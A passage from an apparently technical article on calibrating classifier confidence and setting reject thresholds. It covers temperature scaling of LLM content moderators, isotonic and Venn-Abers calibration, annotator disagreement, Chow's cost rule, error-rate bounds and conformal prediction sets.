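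### What a temperature corrects

All six models were overconfident. For each, Hu used half the items to find the temperature that gave the lowest log loss and measured ECE on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits. The last column gives the ECE of stated confidence on all items, without any correction.

| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
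| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 0.166 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 0.189 |

These are large corrections. With a temperature of 9, a logit gap of 9 between the two labels shrinks to 1, and a confidence of 0.9999 becomes 0.73. Because there are only two labels, the correction doesn't change the decisions or their order by confidence, so all the error rates in the previous table remain the same.

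Stated confidence had a lower ECE than the uncorrected label-token probability for every model, even though it ranked answers less well. After the correction, the label-token probability had the lower ECE for every model except OLMo-2-7B. A developer who can see the token probabilities and has some labelled data therefore has little reason to rely on stated confidence.

A low ECE did not guarantee that a model moderated well. Before correction, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but its confidence scores were of little use for identifying its errors. Averages can also hide poor calibration on one class. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.03 on harmful items but 0.73 on harmless ones, because it confidently flagged nearly everything.

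### Prompts and specialised moderators

The results also depend on the prompt. Hu repeated part of the test with four models and three collections, first rewording the instructions and then swapping the letters for "flag" and "do not flag". Rewording changed the main type of error in one of 12 cases, and swapping the letters changed it in four. After the swap, OLMo-2-7B went from missing 80% of the harmful items in a collection of moral judgements to flagging 73% of the harmless ones. Its label-token probability evidently depended on which letter stood for each label as well as on the text. A developer should test both letter assignments before trusting such a score, and should refit the temperature and threshold after any change to the prompt.

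Hu also tested four specialised moderation models, excluding the moral judgements, which they were not designed for. These models wrongly flagged 4% to 19% of harmless items, compared with an average of 33% for the general-purpose models, and had lower calibration error. However, Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50%, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. WildGuard and Aegis had the best results, but their training data overlap with parts of the benchmark, so their figures may overstate their performance.

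### Models that return only text

Many commercial models do not return token probabilities. Safety-Flag includes one of them, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, for which Hu could record only the verdict and the stated confidence. Developers who use such models can still collect examples of right and wrong answers, which they need anyway to test the system.

Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, use those examples to train a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right. For each new question it receives three kinds of information:

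- The model's stated probability that its own answer is correct.
- Agreement scores from 21 answers. One is the answer under assessment, and the other 20 are random samples. One of these scores, semantic entropy, groups answers with the same meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.
- The model's record on the 20 most similar questions in a reference set, together with how similar they are.

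The last item adds information about the model's past performance on similar questions, which a single answer cannot provide. If a model has often failed on questions about drug doses, its answer to a new one deserves less trust, however confident it sounds.

They tested the method mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, all from 2025, with between 4,326 and 10,000 questions from each of four collections. CommonSense QA and SciQ are multiple-choice tests, so they are the closest to classification. The other two require short free-form answers. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors with the largest model. Each agreement figure is the best of three agreement scores.

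| Questions | Stated confidence | Agreement | Small classifier, all information | Small classifier, no repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSense QA (multiple choice) | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 | 0.747 |
| SciQ (multiple choice) | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.911 | 0.894 |
| Natural Questions (free-form) | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 | 0.735 |
| SimpleQA (free-form) | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.667 |

When given all the information, the small classifier had the highest AUROC in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, and was 0.004 below the highest in the other. Agreement did worse than stated confidence in five of the six multiple-choice comparisons, which fits Hu's results. It did much better on SimpleQA, probably because a model that lacks a fact can produce a different answer each time when it writes freely, but can easily repeat the same wrong choice when it picks from a short list.

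Generating 20 extra answers per question raised the AUROC on SciQ only from 0.895 to 0.911, a gain that has to be weighed against the extra computation. Without the repeated answers, the small classifier beat stated confidence in 11 of the 12 combinations, but usually by less than 0.02. For multiple-choice questions, then, stated confidence already contained most of the useful information.

Calibration improved more clearly. GPT-4.1's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.32 on both free-form sets, and the small classifier reduced it to 0.03 and 0.04. Fitting a temperature to the stated confidence reduced the ECE to 0.016 on Natural Questions, but only to 0.18 on SimpleQA. The temperature matched or beat the small classifier in 6 of the 12 combinations, so it is worth trying first.

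The small classifier works only for the kind of questions the developer trained it on, and it needs a reference set large enough to contain similar questions. The similarity values could indicate that a new question has no close match, but only if the training examples included questions without close matches.

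## Correcting scores so that they work as probabilities

A developer can turn confidence scores into probabilities by comparing them with outcomes on held-out data. If 85% of the answers with a score near 0.95 were right, the correction should turn 0.95 into 0.85. Platt scaling does this for an SVM, and temperature scaling did it for the content moderators. Both methods leave the trained classifier unchanged, so a developer can also correct a model that someone else built, if that model returns its scores.

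The procedure needs three separate sets of labelled data. The developer trains the classifier on the first set, then runs it on the second, the calibration set, to fit a correction that relates its scores to the true labels. The developer then measures ECE, the Brier score or log loss for the corrected scores on the third set. If the developer also uses the third set to choose between several corrections, the result for the chosen one is too favourable, and an unbiased estimate needs a fourth set.

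Random splitting does not guarantee that the sets are independent. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, Sharma (2026) used 7,200 public brain scans showing one of three types of tumour or none. An early version of the study split the files at random and reached 98.9% accuracy. An audit then found that almost half the images belonged to groups of near-duplicates. With each group kept in a single set, accuracy was about 96%. The collection has no patient identifiers, so different slices of one patient's brain may still be in both the training and test data. That could make the confidence values look more reliable than they would be on new patients.

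### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The developer sorts the calibration examples by score and gives each right answer the value 1 and each wrong answer 0. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the method pools the two and gives both their average. It keeps pooling until the values never fall. Here are eight answers:

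| Score | Answer | Starting value | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 0.58 | right | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.64 | wrong | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.71 | right | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.77 | right | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.83 | wrong | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | right | 1 | 1 |
| 0.96 | right | 1 | 1 |

The example also shows how the method overfits. It gives every score of 0.90 or more a probability of 1 based on only two answers, and one error among such scores would make the log loss infinite. The number of steps depends on the data, so with few examples the curve follows chance patterns. With thousands of examples, most steps average over many answers.

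Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared isotonic regression with Platt scaling in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005). Platt scaling did better when the calibration set had fewer than about 1,000 examples, and isotonic regression did at least as well with larger sets.

They also showed that different classifiers distort probabilities in different ways. Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and push probabilities away from 0 and 1. For example, 95% of the moles with a score of 0.8 for "malignant" might be malignant, but only 5% of those with a score of 0.2. Platt's S-shaped curve suits this distortion. Naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent pieces of evidence, pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1 instead. The neural networks of the time were well calibrated without any correction.

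### Venn-Abers prediction

Vladimir Vovk and Ivan Petej developed Venn-Abers prediction, which uses isotonic regression but also shows how much the result depends on a single example. Because it is unknown whether a new answer is right, the method adds it to the calibration set once as wrong and once as right, fitting isotonic regression each time. The two fitted values at the new answer's score, p₀ and p₁, form a range.

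Suppose a new answer has a score of 0.93. Added to the eight answers above as a wrong answer, it is pooled with the four before it, and p₀ is 3/5, or 0.60. Added as a right answer, it gives p₁ = 1. Ordinary isotonic regression would simply return 1. A developer who needs one number can use

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

which is 1/1.4, or 0.71, in this case. The formula keeps the worst-case loss, compared with whichever fit turns out to match the outcome, as small as possible when loss means log loss. It never returns exactly 0 or 1.

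If the calibration examples and the new input are random draws from the same source, one of the two probabilities that bound the range is calibrated, namely the one that matches the true outcome. Nobody knows in advance which one that is, so the guarantee is useful only when the range is narrow. A small calibration set produces wide ranges instead of false certainty. The guarantee does not extend to a hospital whose patients differ from those in the calibration set.

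### Temperature and vector scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit z by the same positive number T before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature T above 1 lowers the probability of the predicted class, and a T below 1 raises it. The developer picks the T with the lowest log loss on the calibration set. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted labels do not change.

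Ordinary temperature scaling fits only one number, which leaves little room for overfitting. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, found that its results hardly changed when they cut a calibration set of 5,000 images to about 250. But if a network is overconfident about benign moles and underconfident about melanomas, a single temperature can't correct both errors, and the fitted value will be a compromise.

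Vector scaling gives each class its own weight and constant, so the logit for class k becomes wₖzₖ + bₖ. This can correct a bias towards one class, but it can also change the predicted label, so the developer has to measure accuracy again. Overfitting is most likely for rare classes. If the calibration set has 12 melanomas, the weight and constant for melanoma depend mostly on those 12 cases. Dirichlet scaling lets each class's corrected score depend on the scores of all the classes, which means fitting 110 parameters for ten classes and about a million for 1,000.

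| Correction | Numbers to fit | Changes labels? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | No | Cannot correct errors that differ between classes |
| Vector scaling | 2 per class | Sometimes | Overfits rare classes |
| Isotonic regression | Depends on the data | Only if fitted to each class | Follows chance patterns in small samples, and creates ties |
| Venn-Abers prediction | Two isotonic fits per new score | Only if fitted to each class | Gives wide ranges when data are scarce |

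The last two methods handle two outcomes at a time. A developer can apply them to whether the chosen label is right or wrong, or can apply them to each class in turn and then rescale the results to sum to one.

### Overconfident and underconfident networks

By 2017 the earlier favourable findings on neural networks no longer held. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Chuan Guo and colleagues found that newer, more accurate networks were systematically overconfident, and that a single temperature corrected most of this. Wang's survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) links the overconfidence to overfitting. Once a large network labels its training examples correctly, further training can still lower the log loss by pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 1. The network may then become too confident on new data while its labels remain just as accurate. Wang lists small training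 sets and weak regularisation (too little restraint on the size of the weights) among the causes.

Some later networks don't fit this pattern. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which vision transformers tended to be better calibrated than convolutional networks. Overconfidence is still common, and Hu's six language models needed temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0 to correct it. But the brain-scan study, published in July 2026, found underconfidence.

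Sharma trained a vision transformer and a convolutional network five times each. Both were underconfident, and the fitted temperatures averaged 0.62. In a four-class network, that temperature raises a confidence of 0.90 to 0.985 if the other three classes have equal logits. On the 1,112 test images, temperature scaling reduced the transformer's ECE from about 0.066 to 0.020 and the convolutional network's from 0.072 to 0.016.

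Sharma attributes the underconfidence to label smoothing, a training technique that lowers the target for the true class slightly below 1. The study used a smoothing of 0.1, which with four classes makes the target 0.925 for the true class and 0.025 for each of the others. A network that matched these targets would report 92.5% confidence while being right 96% of the time. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by training a network without smoothing. If a developer had assumed that all networks are overconfident and softened these scores, the network would have become even more underconfident.

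Averaging 20 passes with dropout did not fix the calibration, as the averaged outputs had ECEs of 0.070 and 0.074. They still ranked the images well. When Sharma withheld the 5% of images with the highest entropy, accuracy on the rest rose to 98%, so about half of all the errors were among the withheld images. The temperature did not affect this result.

### What a correction does to rejection

A correction improves a reject option only if it puts the scores in a better order. As the example of moles A and B showed, rescaling the logits can change the order when there are three classes, but not when there are two.

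In this example, a higher temperature reverses it:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, −5 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

For the second input, two classes score well below the top class, and their probabilities rise with the temperature. The two inputs have equal confidence at a temperature of about 1.46, so any fitted temperature above that reverses their order by confidence.

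Published claims about how calibration affects abstention conflict. Rabanser and Papernot cite a 2022 study by Zhu and colleagues, which argued that calibration can make abstention worse, and a 2023 study by Galil and colleagues, which found that temperature scaling can improve it. Both claims can be true, because the effect depends on the number of classes, the kind of correction and the network's logits.

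Rabanser and Papernot expect temperature scaling to reorder very few inputs, because two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. But two inputs swap places if their confidences are equal at a temperature between 1 and the fitted value, which need not be rare. Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, which found a small effect, are better evidence than their argument. The effect may be larger elsewhere. In the ImageNet test by Liang and colleagues, the logit gap ranked answers far better than softmax at low coverage, and a low enough temperature makes softmax rank answers almost as the logit gap does. However, the temperature with the lowest log loss need not be the one that ranks best.

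Some of the reported benefit may also come from undoing the 32-bit rounding error described earlier, which can improve the ranking even with two classes.

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two inputs, but it creates ties. In the example with eight answers, the fitted probabilities take only four values, so a threshold can accept two, five, seven or all eight answers. A developer who wants to accept four needs something other than the corrected probability to choose between the tied answers. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin, also creates ties. According to Rabanser and Papernot, a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues found that histogram binning, vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling consistently lowered the AUROC for errors.

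A developer can avoid most of these problems by using two numbers. They can use the original score, or whichever score ranks best on held-out data, to decide whether the classifier answers, and show the user the corrected probability that the answer is right.

### Five reasons for imperfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot derive an upper limit on the gap to perfect ordering from the five causes mentioned earlier. At coverage c,

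gap(c) ≤ ambiguity(c) + model limits(c) + ordering(c) + chance + other causes(c)

The ambiguity term is the average probability that even the best possible classifier would be wrong on an accepted input. The model-limits term is how far the actual classifier falls short of the best possible one on those inputs. The ordering term is the accuracy lost because the scores led to the wrong inputs being accepted.

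The five terms can overlap, so their sum can exceed the gap. Suppose a classifier always gives the best possible label, and is right with probability 0.95 on half the inputs and 0.65 on the other half. At 50% coverage, a perfect ordering would have an accuracy of 1, while the best ordering achievable from the inputs would have 0.95. If only two thirds of the accepted inputs come from the easier half, accuracy is 0.85 and the gap is 0.15. Better ordering could recover 0.10 of that. But the ambiguity term, which is the average chance of error on the accepted inputs, is also 0.15, so the terms add up to 0.25.

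Rabanser and Papernot tested the terms with artificial data in the shape of two interlocking crescents, and with several collections of images.

| Term | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Four levels of noise on the crescents; CIFAR images on which human labels disagreed most | Accuracy at a given coverage fell as the noise rose |
| Model limits | A straight boundary and a small network on the crescents; three networks of different size on CIFAR-100 and on 196 types of car | More flexible models came closer to the perfect ordering |
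| Ordering | Four ways of scoring answers, on the three CIFAR-100 networks | Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most |
| Chance | None; the size of this term follows from theory | Four times as many test cases halve it |
| Other causes | Distorted crescents, corrupted images, and tissue samples from another hospital | The gap grew with the change in the data |

Comparing network sizes cannot fully separate model limits from ordering, because a larger network usually ranks its answers differently as well as labelling more of them correctly. The general direction of the results is still useful to a developer, who might otherwise spend time recalibrating a network that is too small.

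In the ordering experiment, temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly changed the ranking of answers. Self-adaptive training slightly improved both. Deep ensembles improved the ranking most, because averaging lowers confidence on inputs where the networks disagree.

The same study includes a test that a developer can run before building an ensemble. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small second network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features, using images outside the classifier's training set. If the second network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the features contain information that the confidence score doesn't reflect.

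On CIFAR-10, the second network gained almost nothing as training went on. On CIFAR-100, it gained a clear advantage over softmax, with or without temperature scaling, but not over self-adaptive training or an ensemble. On the car images, it had little to gain over the ensemble but more over the other methods. The test measures squared error, which improves with better calibration as well as better ordering, so an advantage over uncorrected softmax could come from softmax's overconfidence alone. The advantage that remained after temperature scaling is stronger evidence that the softmax scores were poorly ordered.

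### When experts disagree about the label

Every correction so far compares confidence with a single true label. For some inputs, careful people choose different labels, and developers usually keep only the label with the most votes. If 70 of 100 people label a blurred photograph "cat" and 30 label it "dog", the calibration set records only "cat".

Tao and colleagues instead call a classifier calibrated if its confidence matches how often a randomly chosen annotator would agree with its prediction. For the blurred photograph, the right confidence in "cat" is then 0.70, and a classifier that reports 0.99 is overconfident even though most annotators chose "cat".

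When annotators disagree about an image, temperature scaling on majority labels moves the confidence in the wrong direction. Suppose a two-class network gives "cat" a logit lead of 2, which is a confidence of 0.88. The recorded label for photographs like this one is always "cat", so their log loss keeps falling as the temperature goes down and the confidence approaches 1. Matching the annotators would take a temperature of about 2.4, which lowers the confidence to about 0.70. The fitted temperature also depends on the clear cases in the calibration set, but the ambiguous ones pull it too low.

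Tao and colleagues first demonstrated this on artificial data with two clear clusters and an ambiguous one in between, where annotators split 70 to 30. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE against individual annotators' labels from 6.26% to 9.64%.

They then tested several corrections on four collections, with two networks for each. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. ChaosNLI has 100 human judgements for each of 3,113 pairs of sentences, on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST, contain images of skin disease. Neither has published labels from several doctors for each image, so the researchers simulated the annotators. The table gives the ECE against individual annotators' labels for one network per collection.

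| Correction | CIFAR-10H | ChaosNLI | ISIC 2019 | DermaMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 27.8% | 25.9% | 34.6% |
| Temperature, majority labels | 4.3% | 10.6% | 18.7% | 22.3% |
| Temperature, all annotators' labels | 1.5% | 3.2% | 9.8% | 5.1% |
| Temperature, one random annotator per case | 1.5% | 2.8% | 10.1% | 5.1% |
| Temperature, majority labels softened by the network's own doubt | 1.6% | 4.2% | 9.3% | 5.1% |
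| Dirichlet scaling, all annotators' labels | 1.3% | 2.6% | 8.4% | 3.9% |

Changing the labels helped far more than using a more flexible correction. Dirichlet scaling fitted to majority labels was worse than a single temperature in seven of the eight tests, and only marginally better in the other. Isotonic regression fitted to the annotators' votes often had the lowest ECE (1.8% on ISIC 2019, for example), but its Brier scores were worse than Dirichlet scaling's.

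The fourth row matters most for a developer with a limited budget. One label per case, from a randomly chosen annotator, was enough to fit the temperature, because disagreement between annotators appears across the calibration set even though each case has only one label. Several labels per case are still useful for finding out which inputs people disagree about.

The method in the fifth row needs no extra labels. It measures the network's average uncertainty about the majority label and spreads that amount of probability evenly over the classes. This assumes that the network's uncertainty reflects human disagreement, which was not always true. For the second network on ISIC 2019, the method produced a temperature of 3.98, compared with 2.68 using the annotators' labels, and reduced ECE only from 17.0% to 15.5%.

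The skin-disease results are weaker evidence than the other two because the simulated doctors' disagreement depended only on the diagnosis, while real disagreement varies from image to image. The simulated doctors were as likely to disagree about an obvious melanoma as about a borderline one.

Dogah ran a similar comparison with three networks on CIFAR-10H and three language models on each of two parts of ChaosNLI. For each of the nine combinations, Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another to the annotators' votes, then measured both Brier scores against the votes. The temperature fitted to single labels scored worse every time, by 0.002 to 0.003 on the CIFAR-10H photographs and by 0.045 to 0.134 on the ChaosNLI sentences. Isotonic regression gave the same pattern.

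Disagreement may not be the only reason the effect differs in size between photographs and sentences. Dogah fitted the first temperature on a separate validation set and the second on half of the test collection. Because ChaosNLI consists of sentences chosen for their ambiguity, the second temperature had the advantage of being fitted to the same kind of input as the test. Dogah also chose the second temperature to minimise the Brier score directly, while the first was chosen to minimise log loss. Tao and colleagues fitted their corrections to the same inputs with different labels, which isolates the effect of the labels better.

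Dogah also suggests that the problem grows with the size of the model, but the evidence is weak. On photographs the increase was from 0.002 to 0.003. On one part of ChaosNLI the penalty rose from 0.045 to 0.053, but the largest model there was right only 53% of the time, compared with 75% for the smallest. On the other part the order reversed. Dogah sets that result aside because all three models were only 50% to 53% accurate, but the same objection applies to the largest model on the first part.

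Whether annotators' votes are the right target depends on what the user wants to predict. Votes are the best evidence available of how people would understand a sentence, but a pathologist can later establish whether a mole is malignant. If 90% of dermatologists call a mole benign from a photograph, the proportion of such moles that are malignant may not be 10%. Calibrating to their votes gives the probability that another dermatologist would call the mole benign, but a patient deciding on a biopsy needs the probability of cancer.

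## Deciding when the classifier should not answer

To turn a confidence score into a reject option, a developer has to set a threshold, and the oldest way to do so is to compare costs. Answering a case costs, on average, the probability of an error times the cost of an error. Rejecting it costs one review. The classifier should therefore reject when

probability of error > cost of a review ÷ cost of an error

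Under Chow's rule, if an error is 50 times as bad as a review, the classifier should answer only when its chance of error is at most 1/50, or 2%, so its confidence must be at least 98%. The rule assumes that reviewers are always right, but they also make mistakes.

Chow (1957) derived the optimum rejection rule for machines that read printed characters, minimising either the expected cost, when the costs are set in advance, or the error rate for a given rejection rate. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), he added that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold, which is the highest probability of error the machine accepts. If the threshold drops from 2% to 1.9%, each newly rejected case had about a 2% chance of being wrong, so rejecting it removes about 0.02 errors on average. A developer with correct probabilities could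 therefore calculate the error rate from unlabelled inputs.

The rule depends only on which side of a threshold a probability falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes, where a review is 0.2 times as bad as an error. The classifier answers "positive" if the probability of that class is above 0.8, "negative" if it is below 0.2, and rejects in between. Whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference, so calibration matters most near the thresholds. With two classes, the more likely class always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a review is never worthwhile if it is more than half as bad as an error.

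### Errors of unequal cost

A missed cancer usually costs more than a false alarm. Suppose that, measured in reviews, a missed melanoma costs 500, a false alarm costs 10 and a review costs 1. If p is the probability that a mole is malignant, the expected costs are

- 500 × p for the answer "benign"
- 10 × (1 − p) for the answer "malignant"
- 1 for a review.

"Benign" has the lowest expected loss when the probability of malignancy, p, is below 0.002, and "malignant" has the lowest when p is above 0.9. The system should send everything in between to a doctor. A mole classified as benign with 99% confidence therefore goes to review, while one classified as malignant with 92% confidence gets an automatic answer. No single confidence threshold can produce both decisions. With more classes, the developer calculates the expected loss of each answer by multiplying the probability of each possible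 true class by the loss if that class is correct, then adding the results. The system chooses the answer with the lowest expected loss, or review if its loss is lower.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also allows the cost of a review to vary from case to case. A hospital might assign a higher cost at night, when few radiologists are on duty.

### When the probabilities or costs are wrong

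If a classifier reports 98% confidence for answers that are right 95% of the time, and a wrong answer is as harmful as 50 reviews, the expected harm of accepting each answer equals 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 reviews. Rejecting it would require only one review. When the same distortion applies to all answers, the developer can correct the scores or raise the threshold. When the distortion differs between classes, no single threshold works for all of them. For example, answers with a score of 0.98 might be right 99% of the time for "benign" but only 90% of the time for "melanoma".

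*Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study from 2000, argues that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. It reports better results on remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each class. The same reasoning supports the local thresholds for LVQ described earlier.

Costs can be harder to obtain than probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of setting the costs for disengaging a car's autopilot. But any threshold implies a cost, since a system that answers at 90% confidence treats an error as no worse than ten reviews. If a developer can't get a figure from doctors, the developer can ask whether they accept the one implied by a proposed threshold. If the doctors put the cost of an error between 20 and 100 reviews, the threshold should be between 95% and 99%.

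### Fixing the coverage or the selective risk

A developer without agreed costs can seek either the lowest selective risk at a required coverage or the highest coverage at a tolerated selective risk, two versions of the problem that Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) takes the first approach, using two separate limits on rejection rates instead of costs.

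A developer can easily set the coverage, which is the share of inputs the classifier answers. For 80% coverage, the developer scores 1,000 held-out inputs and sets the threshold just above the 200th lowest score. This requires no labels and suits a clinic whose doctors can review only a fifth of the cases, but it does not guarantee that the answers are accurate. In Hu's test of content moderation models, OLMo-2-7B still got 29% of its decisions wrong at 80% coverage.

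Fixing the selective risk limits the error rate among the cases the classifier answers, and the number of cases sent for review then depends on the classifier. This approach requires labelled data, and the error rate observed on that data can be lower than the true rate. Suppose a developer keeps lowering the threshold as long as the error rate among answered cases in the calibration set stays below 1%. This search favours thresholds that have low error rates on the calibration set by chance, so the true error rate may well be above 1%.

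### Bounding the error rate at one threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore ask for a threshold whose true selective risk exceeds the target with a probability of at most δ, such as 5%. Their method starts from an exact bound for a single threshold. If the classifier answers n labelled cases and gets k of them wrong, the upper bound b on its error rate solves

Σ C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

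where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. The bound is thus the error rate at which so good a result would have a probability of only δ. With 3 errors in 500 answers, the observed rate is 0.6% and the 95% bound is about 1.5%.

With no errors, the equation shrinks to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, so the number of cases needed is

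n = ln δ ÷ ln(1 − b)

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate on answered cases is below 0.1%, a developer needs at least 2,995 answered cases without an error (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999). If the classifier answers 70% of inputs, the developer has to collect about 4,280 inputs but only needs to label the answered ones. One error among the answers raises the requirement to about 4,740 answered cases, and two errors raise it to about 6,290.

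The developer has to choose the test size beforehand. Suppose a team tests 2,995 cases, finds one error and extends the test to 4,742 cases. A classifier with a true error rate of exactly 0.1% then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

A classifier that meets the target can still fail the test. One with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without an error. At 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, the chance rises to 74%. To have a fair chance of passing, a team needs either a much better classifier than the target requires or a larger test that allows some errors.

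Rare classes require even more data. To show that a system misses fewer than 1% of melanomas, a developer has to test it on 299 melanomas without a miss. If one mole in 100 is malignant, a random sample with that many melanomas contains about 30,000 moles.

The number of answers needed to support a claimed error rate also depends on the formula. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on abstention in scientific reasoning, uses Hoeffding's inequality. For n answered cases, the probability that the observed and true selective risks differ by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). This bound is simple and holds for any error rate, but it doesn't account for the lower variance of rare errors. Showing an error rate below 0.1% this way would require about 1.8 million answers without an error. The paper concludes more generally that estimates of selective risk become unstable at very low coverage,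 where few answered cases remain.

### Choosing among many thresholds

The 2,995 cases are enough only for a threshold fixed in advance. If a developer tests 20 unsafe thresholds on the same data, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes would be 64% if the tests were independent. Neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same cases, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be far above 5%. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) treats the correction for multiple tests and the choice of bound as the two main design decisions.

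The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of tests. Geifman and El-Yaniv keep that number small with a binary search. Their procedure sorts the m calibration cases by confidence and tests a threshold in the middle. If the upper bound on the error rate is below the target, it tries a lower threshold to gain coverage; otherwise, it tries a higher one. Each step halves the range, so 5,000 cases need only 13 tests, each at δ/13.

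The proof is only sketched, and it treats each tested threshold as if it were fixed before anyone saw the labels. But from the second step on, the threshold depends on earlier test results, so dividing δ by 13 does not strictly account for every threshold the search could have reached. A developer who needs a strict guarantee can list all candidate thresholds in advance and divide δ by their number. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for a system that checks mathematical answers by translating them into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

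The same paper describes a way to avoid the correction. The developer picks the threshold on one set of labelled data and tests it once, at the full δ, on another. This takes extra data, and if the threshold fails, the developer cannot simply try the next one on the same test set.

*I-CALM* (2026), a study of abstention in language models, uses a third option, fixed-sequence testing. The developer orders the thresholds in advance from strict to lenient, tests each at the full δ and stops at the first failure. Suppose the fifth threshold is the first unsafe one. It passes its test with probability at most δ, and the procedure never reaches later thresholds unless the fifth passes. The probability of accepting any unsafe threshold is therefore at most δ.

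This order has a weakness because the strictest thresholds accept few cases. If the first threshold accepts 100 cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 3% even with no errors, so the procedure would stop immediately if the target were 1%. *I-CALM* therefore starts from several points in the sequence and divides δ among them.

With these corrections, the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. The table shows how many cases the classifier must answer without an error for a developer to show an error rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence.

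| How the developer chooses the threshold | δ for each test | Answered cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, fixed in advance | 5% | 2,995 |
| Fixed sequence with five starting points | 1% | 4,603 |
| Binary search with 13 tests | 0.38% | 5,558 |
| Any of 1,000 listed thresholds | 0.005% | 9,899 |

Geifman and El-Yaniv tried their procedure on image classifiers, with δ at 0.1% and the maximum softmax probability as the score. They chose the threshold on half of each standard validation set and checked it on the other half.

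| Network and images | Target error | Error on the second half | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.9% | 79% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 5% | 4.1% | 45% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 5% | 4.7% | 49% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2% | 1.6% | 26% |

In all 38 reported runs, the error on the second half stayed below the bound, so the gap in the proof caused no visible failures. The networks are old and newer ones would answer more images, but the limits set by sample size still apply. With about 5,000 calibration images and this δ, the bound could not fall below 0.19%, even for a classifier that answered every image correctly.

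### Prediction sets

In conformal prediction, the classifier instead returns a set of labels, and a larger set indicates more doubt. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the idea from the late 1990s. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the common split version for any trained model. The developer needs a calibration set and a nonconformity score, a number that is higher when a label fits an input less well. A simple score for a classifier is 1 minus the probability it gives the label.

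With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error allowance, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the nonconformity score of the true label for each of the 99 cases.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. In general, with n cases and an allowance of α, this is number (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new input, return every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The set then includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. Mole A from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, gets the set "benign or melanoma". Mole B, with 0.691, 0.154 and 0.154, gets all three labels. A mole with 0.95 for "benign" gets only that label.

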